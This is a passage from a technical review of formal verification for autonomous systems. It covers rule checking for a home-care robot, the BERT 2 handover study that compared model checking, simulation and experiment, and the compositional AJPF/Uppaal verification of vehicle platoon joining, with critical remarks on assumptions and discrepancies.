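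The model allows a doorbell that rings forever, which may make some of these failures seem artificial. An analyst could rule out such a doorbell with an extra assumption, but under the fridge rule a single interruption may still be enough to lose an order. Warning about the fridge has priority 60 and going to the sofa has priority 40, so an open fridge door can stop the robot on its way to the sofa. The warning also sets the robot's goal of going to the sofa to false, so nothing makes the robot resume the trip unless the resident repeats the order.

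Either the fridge or the doorbell can cut off the medicine reminder too, because it has priority 50 and is interruptible. This gap is more serious than the missing reminder in the 2015 formula, because the robot may start a reminder and not finish it.

Dixon and colleagues had predicted all seven results from the priorities, so they found no unexpected bugs. Still, their findings undermine the claim about four models. More detailed models of the resident added less assurance than a model of the robot's own scheduling would have. The 2015 article does not discuss the conflicting results.

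The NuSMV study also suggests that the kind of over-approximation that worked for the aircraft is a better way to handle an unpredictable person. The robot's rules respond to sensor readings and commands, not to the person directly, so a model that allows every combination of these inputs covers any resident, along with visitors and faulty sensors. But fewer useful properties hold in such a model, and someone has to check whether each failure could happen in a real house. Dixon and colleagues' model comes close to this, though they simplified the timing by leaving out delays of a minute or less.

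### Translating new rules automatically

A proof about 31 rules goes out of date when someone adds another. Webster and colleagues imagined residents teaching the robot new behaviours, such as a medicine reminder at 10 p.m., and each addition being checked for compatibility with the existing rules. Translating every change by hand would make these checks impractical.

Gainer built a tool called CRutoN to automate the translation and described it in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, a student dissertation that the University of Liverpool issued as a technical report in 2017. CRutoN converts the database's rules into a compact intermediate form and then into input for NuSMV. The database has no fixed syntax, so users describe each new kind of rule to the tool once, after which it can translate every rule of that kind.

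Gainer tested CRutoN on the rules that Dixon and colleagues had translated by hand. It needed the user's help only once, for a behaviour with no preconditions. Seven equivalent properties gave the same results as in the manual model, which is also some evidence that the manual translation was right. The automatic models had more reachable states than the manual one, partly because they represent each choice on the robot's screen as several steps instead of one. CRutoN also handled a second set of rules with new syntax. However, it assumes that the behaviours the resident can choose from have no preconditions, and if that were false, the model would misrepresent the robot.

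### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

CRutoN removes one source of human error but cannot show that a model matches a real robot and a real person. The project behind the Care-O-bot work approached this problem by combining methods. Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* describes formal verification at Liverpool, simulation at Bristol and validation with users at Hertfordshire.

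In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) combined the methods on a different robot. BERT 2, a humanoid upper body in Bristol, hands a person an object during a joint assembly task. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team set a target success rate of 95% for use in a factory and 60% for research.

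They estimated the success rate in three ways, investigated the disagreements and corrected the models:

| Method, in order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking with guessed sensor reliability | Almost 100% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Real robot with ten volunteers, 100 trials | 88% |
| Simulation after tuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Model checking after corrections | 88.0% |

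The first two figures differed mainly because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, a failure the formal model did not include. But the simulation exaggerated the problem, since the simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, while the real robot dropped it in 3 of 100 separate trials.

The experiment then exposed a subtler mistake. When the team put the measured sensor failure rates into the formal model, its result stayed at almost 100%. The model let the robot keep taking new readings until they were all correct, so one bad reading hardly mattered. But the measured rates were for whole handovers, not individual readings. Allowing each sensor only one result per handover lowered the figure to 90%, and adding dropped objects and a rare software crash lowered it to 88%. The crash had appeared once in the 500 tuned simulations and never in the trials with volunteers.

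The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The team had tuned the simulation to match the experiment, and the final result from the model checker is simply the product of the rates they had fed into it:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The first three rates come from the same 100 trials as the 88% they supposedly corroborate. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range still supports the team's conclusion that the robot meets the 60% target and misses the 95% one. The more valuable results are the mistakes and faults the team found by asking why the methods disagreed.

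Simulation and experiment also disagreed on the requirement that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot did so in all 446 simulated cases but failed in 10 of 98 with real people. The results differed because the experiment judged readiness by watching the person, while the simulation relied on the sensor readings and so checked only whether the robot acted correctly on them.

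Not every method could test every requirement. The formal model did not include speed, so it could not test the rule that the robot must start at a restricted speed. The real robot broke that rule in 20 of 98 trials. The experiment could not show whether the robot would hold on to the object if the person was not ready to take it, because the volunteers were always ready.

These volunteers were far more predictable than a resident at home. Eight of the ten had a background in robotics, and all practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. The formal model includes a probability that the person gets bored or distracted and abandons the task, but the team set it to zero.

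## How can a vehicle platoon be verified when it is too complex to check whole?

Every vehicle in a platoon has its own decision-making program, whereas the aircraft and the home robot each had only one in total. The platoon's programs must coordinate by radio while the vehicles drive a few metres apart. Supporters hope platoons will relieve congested motorways and save fuel, because vehicles that drive close together meet less wind resistance.

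### Joining in front of a lorry

Kamali and colleagues wrote their agents around a fixed joining procedure. Suppose a van wants to enter the platoon in front of a lorry. With the distances that Kamali and colleagues gave in a 2016 preprint of the study, the steps are:

1. The van's agent asks the lead vehicle, or leader, for a place in front of the lorry.
2. If the platoon has room, the leader tells the lorry to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres.
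3. When the lorry reports that the gap is ready, the leader sends the van an agreement.
4. The van's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The van's agent switches on automatic speed control, and the van approaches the vehicle ahead.
6. When the van is less than 20 metres from that vehicle, its agent switches on automatic steering and notifies the leader.
7. The leader tells the lorry to close the gap to about 5 metres, then confirms that the van has joined.

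The team set three safety requirements for joining. The van must not change lane before it has the leader's agreement. It must be in the correct lane and approach the vehicle ahead before autonomous control begins. Automatic steering must wait until the van is close enough. (Read literally, the second requirement conflicts with step 5, where the van approaches under automatic speed control. The team's formula requires only that the van believe it has changed lane.)

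The leader handles one request at a time. Otherwise, a car might drop back to leave while the lorry behind it drops back to let the van in. If the car left first, the two gaps would merge, and the platoon could hit the van if it tried to close the combined gap.

### Two tools with opposite weaknesses

AJPF checks the agent's real code but has no clocks for modelling time. It is also at least ten times slower than Java PathFinder, which it is built on, and it explores every combination of beliefs and messages, so each added vehicle multiplies the work. *Verse* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying scenarios with several moving agents, shows similar growth in its model of a braking platoon. N vehicles have 3<sup>N</sup> combinations of driving modes, or 81 for four vehicles and 59,049 for ten.

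Uppaal checks timed automata, which are state machines whose moves can depend on clocks. For example, a vehicle automaton might start a clock when it receives the command to change lane and report success after 15 to 25 seconds. Uppaal can handle a whole platoon of such automata, but it cannot represent beliefs or intentions and cannot read Gwendolen code.

The team split the problem in two because they judged that a single logic covering time, beliefs and intentions, though possible in principle, would be too complex. AJPF checks each agent's code in an environment without clocks, and Uppaal checks a timed model of the whole platoon with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs.

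### Why the two checks add up

For two vehicles, the full system is

S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

where A is an agent, V is a vehicle's controls and surroundings, Comms is the radio link and ∥ means "running alongside". A prime marks a simplified version. V′ and Comms′ have no clocks, so "a reply within three seconds" becomes "a reply eventually". A′ keeps the agent's messages and commands but drops its reasoning. The requirements also come in two parts, φₐ about agents and φₜ about timing. Theorem 1 states that if

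- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ,
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ,

then S satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

The proof starts from the fact that removing the clocks only adds behaviours. V′ and Comms′ are therefore over-approximations, so whatever AJPF proves with them also holds with the timed versions. Each belief property concerns a single agent, so the results for the two agents can be combined. The agents' code contains no timing constraints, so replacing A with A′ leaves the platoon's timing unchanged, and Uppaal's result also holds for the real agents.

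The theorem therefore requires that each belief property concern only one agent and that the agents add no delay of their own. The team justifies the second condition by noting that the agents compute quickly. The theorem also does not cover requirements that combine beliefs with deadlines, such as "within two seconds of losing the signal, the agent believes that the link is down".

### From 1,396 states to 29

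To obtain A′, the team had AJPF explore the agent and record every state it reached. They then removed the internal beliefs and intentions, deleted the 650 states that this left empty, and merged equivalent states. Finally, they shrank the model further by repeatedly applying two more rules for merging states.

| Stage | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF's record of the agent | 1,396 | 2,361 |
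| After removing empty states and merging duplicates | 174 | 519 |
| After the two further rules | 89 | 560 |
| After repeating them until nothing changed | 34 | not given |
| Final Uppaal automaton | 29 | not given |

The team finished the last automaton by hand because AJPF and Uppaal divide up events differently. One AJPF state can contain both a new belief and an action, which must be two separate steps in Uppaal. The manual work reopens a small gap between model and code, since a mistake could make A′ behave differently from A, and the theorem would no longer apply. It was still an improvement on the preprint, for which the team had built the whole Uppaal model by hand and then tested formulas about its behaviour on the agent code. *Formal Verification of Multi-agent Plans for Vehicle Platooning* (Nguyen Van and Geihs, 2020) describes a program that automatically translates agents' plans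 into Uppaal's format.

### What the checks established

The main AJPF property says that the van does not change lane until it believes it has the leader's agreement. In simplified notation, it is

□(G join → (¬A changeLane W B agreement))

where W means "unless": the van refrains from changing lane unless and until it holds the belief. The team also printed a special case:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬A changeLane

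This covers only runs in which the agreement never comes. A van that changed lane one second before the agreement arrived would satisfy it. The team printed several other properties in this weaker form, for brevity. The agent's code does rule out the early lane change, because the relevant plan has the agreement in its guard:

`+!joining : B agreement, ~B changed_lane <- change_lane; *changed_lane`

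Kamali and colleagues say in one place that verifying the agent took about 20 minutes, but in their conclusion they say that some properties took 12 hours. The preprint gives 12 hours in both places, so they may have updated one figure and missed the other.

In Uppaal, the team checked a leader and three vehicles. They proved that whenever a vehicle has an agreement to join, the vehicle behind its place has already opened a gap, that a request always leads to such a gap, and that the gap has closed again by the time the vehicle has joined. They also checked two limits on how long joining and leaving take. The checks took less than three seconds because the leader handles requests in sequence and few events can overlap. The team says the same check works for a platoon of any length with more vehicles added to the model, but each length needs its own run, so this is not a proof for all lengths.

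The time limits do not follow from the task times in the paper. Joining consists of opening the gap, changing lane, closing up and restoring the spacing, while leaving consists only of increasing the spacing and changing lane. Adding up the shortest and longest times gives these totals:

| Task | Printed times | If setting the spacing takes 20 ± 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the spacing | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
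| Change lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| Close up | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| Restore the spacing | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| **Joining, total** | 30–70 s | 50–90 s |
| **Leaving, total** | 20–40 s | 30–50 s |

The paper reports proving limits of 50–90 seconds for joining and 30–50 for leaving, which match the right-hand column. No other change to a single task time makes both totals fit. The preprint has the same task times and limits. A misprint is the most likely explanation, and checking the value in the team's public Uppaal model would confirm it or rule it out.

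The right value matters for safety because the leader tells the lorry to close the gap if the van does not report back within the longest expected time. If a real lane change took longer than the model allows, the lorry could start closing the gap while the van was still moving into it. Only the lorry's distance-keeping controls, which the study does not verify, would then prevent a collision.

### The lane change that always succeeded

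The team's first environment model contained a more serious error. In the model, every lane change the agent requested succeeded, so verification did not reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed one. The team discovered this omission in simulation, then corrected the environment model and the agent.

Theorem 1 requires V′ to allow everything that V allows. If V included failed lane changes, V′ broke this condition. If V left them out too, the condition held and the theorem was correct, but only for a vehicle that never fails to change lane. The second case is worse because checking V′ against V could not reveal the problem. A proof about a real platoon must also link V to the real vehicle.

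Kamali and colleagues accept that real systems cannot be formally verified, and write that simulation and physical tests must show whether the models are realistic. Dixon's team let the home robot's sensors send any input, but AJPF could not handle that many combinations for the platoon agent. Kamali and colleagues therefore supplied only inputs that seemed plausible in practice, and they acknowledge that this gives no assurance about completely unexpected ones.

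The opposite error, a model that allows too much, is easier to notice. When a lane-change model in *Verse* omitted one condition, it still allowed runs in which a car stays in its lane, and the tool correctly reported the resulting collision.

### Lost messages, vehicle controls and small rovers

The corrected model still assumes that every message arrives. The team defends this assumption by arguing that unreliable communication is unacceptable in a platoon, so the platoon would dissolve if it occurred. But the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving the platoon, or for keeping it safe during a short delay. When the team added both, AJPF could no longer verify any property, so their defence relies on code they had not managed to verify. They hoped that a simpler model of the agent's goals, beliefs and intentions would solve the problem.

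The team also left the speed and steering controllers to control engineers, whose methods they describe as well established. Rashid, Siddique and Hasan (2018), in *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies*, object that model-checking studies of platoons leave out the physics. They used a proof assistant to establish when a platoon is stable, meaning that an error in spacing shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. Their proofs complement the agent proofs but don't replace them, since a stable platoon could still let a van in without permission. However, the control problem is less settled than the team suggests. Researchers are still working out how to keep distances safe just after a new vehicle merges ahead of a platoon, as in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026).

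The physical tests were modest. According to the project's website, Verifiable Autonomy, a small Jaguar rover joined a leader and one follower in January 2017. It joined at the rear, so no other vehicle had to open a gap. The team was moving the software to a real vehicle and planned more tests.

### Adding space

The 2017 study assumed that lane changes were carried out safely. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller to justify that assumption. Each vehicle has a reservation, which covers its own length and the distance it needs to stop. Before changing lane, it places a claim on the space it would move into, much as a driver uses a turn signal. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits. If the overlap persists, the controller abandons the lane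 change and notifies the agent. Once there is no overlap, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes during the move.

The three authors checked a leader and four vehicles in Uppaal. The system could not get stuck, vehicles could still join and leave, and the old time limits still held, because the authors took the waiting time out of the existing allowance for a lane change. For safety, they built on Linker's earlier proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The property is

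□¬∃c (c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩)

The proof shows that no other vehicle's reservation ever overlaps vehicle e's. It assumes that all vehicles keep their distance and that none turns a claim into a reservation while there is an overlap. These assumptions also apply to traffic outside the platoon, so the proof does not cover a human driver who cuts in.

The definition of a reservation also fits a platoon badly. A car at 90 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 39 metres to stop, but the preprint's normal gap is about 5 metres, so reservations would overlap all the time. A usable definition would have to account for the distance the vehicle ahead also needs to stop.

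Kamali and colleagues did not run AJPF again, because they had changed only the parts around the agent. The chief benefit of the decomposition is that a new component need not invalidate every earlier proof. However, they also mention minor changes to the agent program, and a proof about the old code may not hold after even a small edit. They removed the random lane-change failures from the vehicle model. In 2017 these failures represented human error, but the follow-up treats them as representing possible collisions. The model no longer seems to include a driver who fails to change lane on a clear road.

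Others are trying to handle space and time together. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) puts both into one logic and uses a vehicle joining a platoon as a test case.

### Vehicles that learn their decisions

All these proofs assume that the agent's plans stay the same. Kamali and colleagues mention that another module could generate new plans, but leave this out of their study. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that most BDI agents still have predetermined plans, though researchers propose dozens of new ways to add machine learning to them every year.

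Whether the method still works depends on what the learned component does. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a program trained by trial and error controls the joining manoeuvre, but explicit rules still determine whether a platoon may accept the vehicle. For instance, the platoon must not already be handling another vehicle. If someone wrote these rules as a Gwendolen agent, AJPF could check them. The learned controller would then be part of V, and Theorem 1 would need a model that covers everything the controller might do and includes reliable time limits.

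Such a model is hard to obtain. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop that Fisher, Dennis and Linker took part in, describes tools that can verify properties of neural networks, including networks that control a machine. But according to the report, combining such results into guarantees about a whole system is an open problem.

If the decision itself is learned, AJPF has no plans to explore, so the decomposition fails at its first step. The workshop report suggests using a BDI agent as a "safety shell" that intercepts a learned controller's unsafe actions. In a platoon, the learned program could propose a lane change at any moment, but the shell would pass the command on only if it believed that the leader had agreed. AJPF could check the shell against proposals in any order, so the permission rule would hold however the program had learned to drive. The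 shell could not guarantee that the van would ever join, because the learned program might never propose a lane change. The shell would also need a separate rule, and accurate beliefs, for every other danger it was meant to prevent.

Researchers continue to recommend verified BDI agents for important decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes Gwendolen and AJPF, and suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so that non-specialists can check that they express the right requirements. However, Agiollo and Omicini warn that developers are increasingly building agents around machine-learning models and treating explicit beliefs and intentions as unnecessary.

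Besides learning, a robot can go beyond a fixed set of plans by running a model checker on board to work out what to do next, as described in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025). The paper cites the platoon study's combination of AJPF and Uppaal as an example of how one might add safety guarantees at the design stage.
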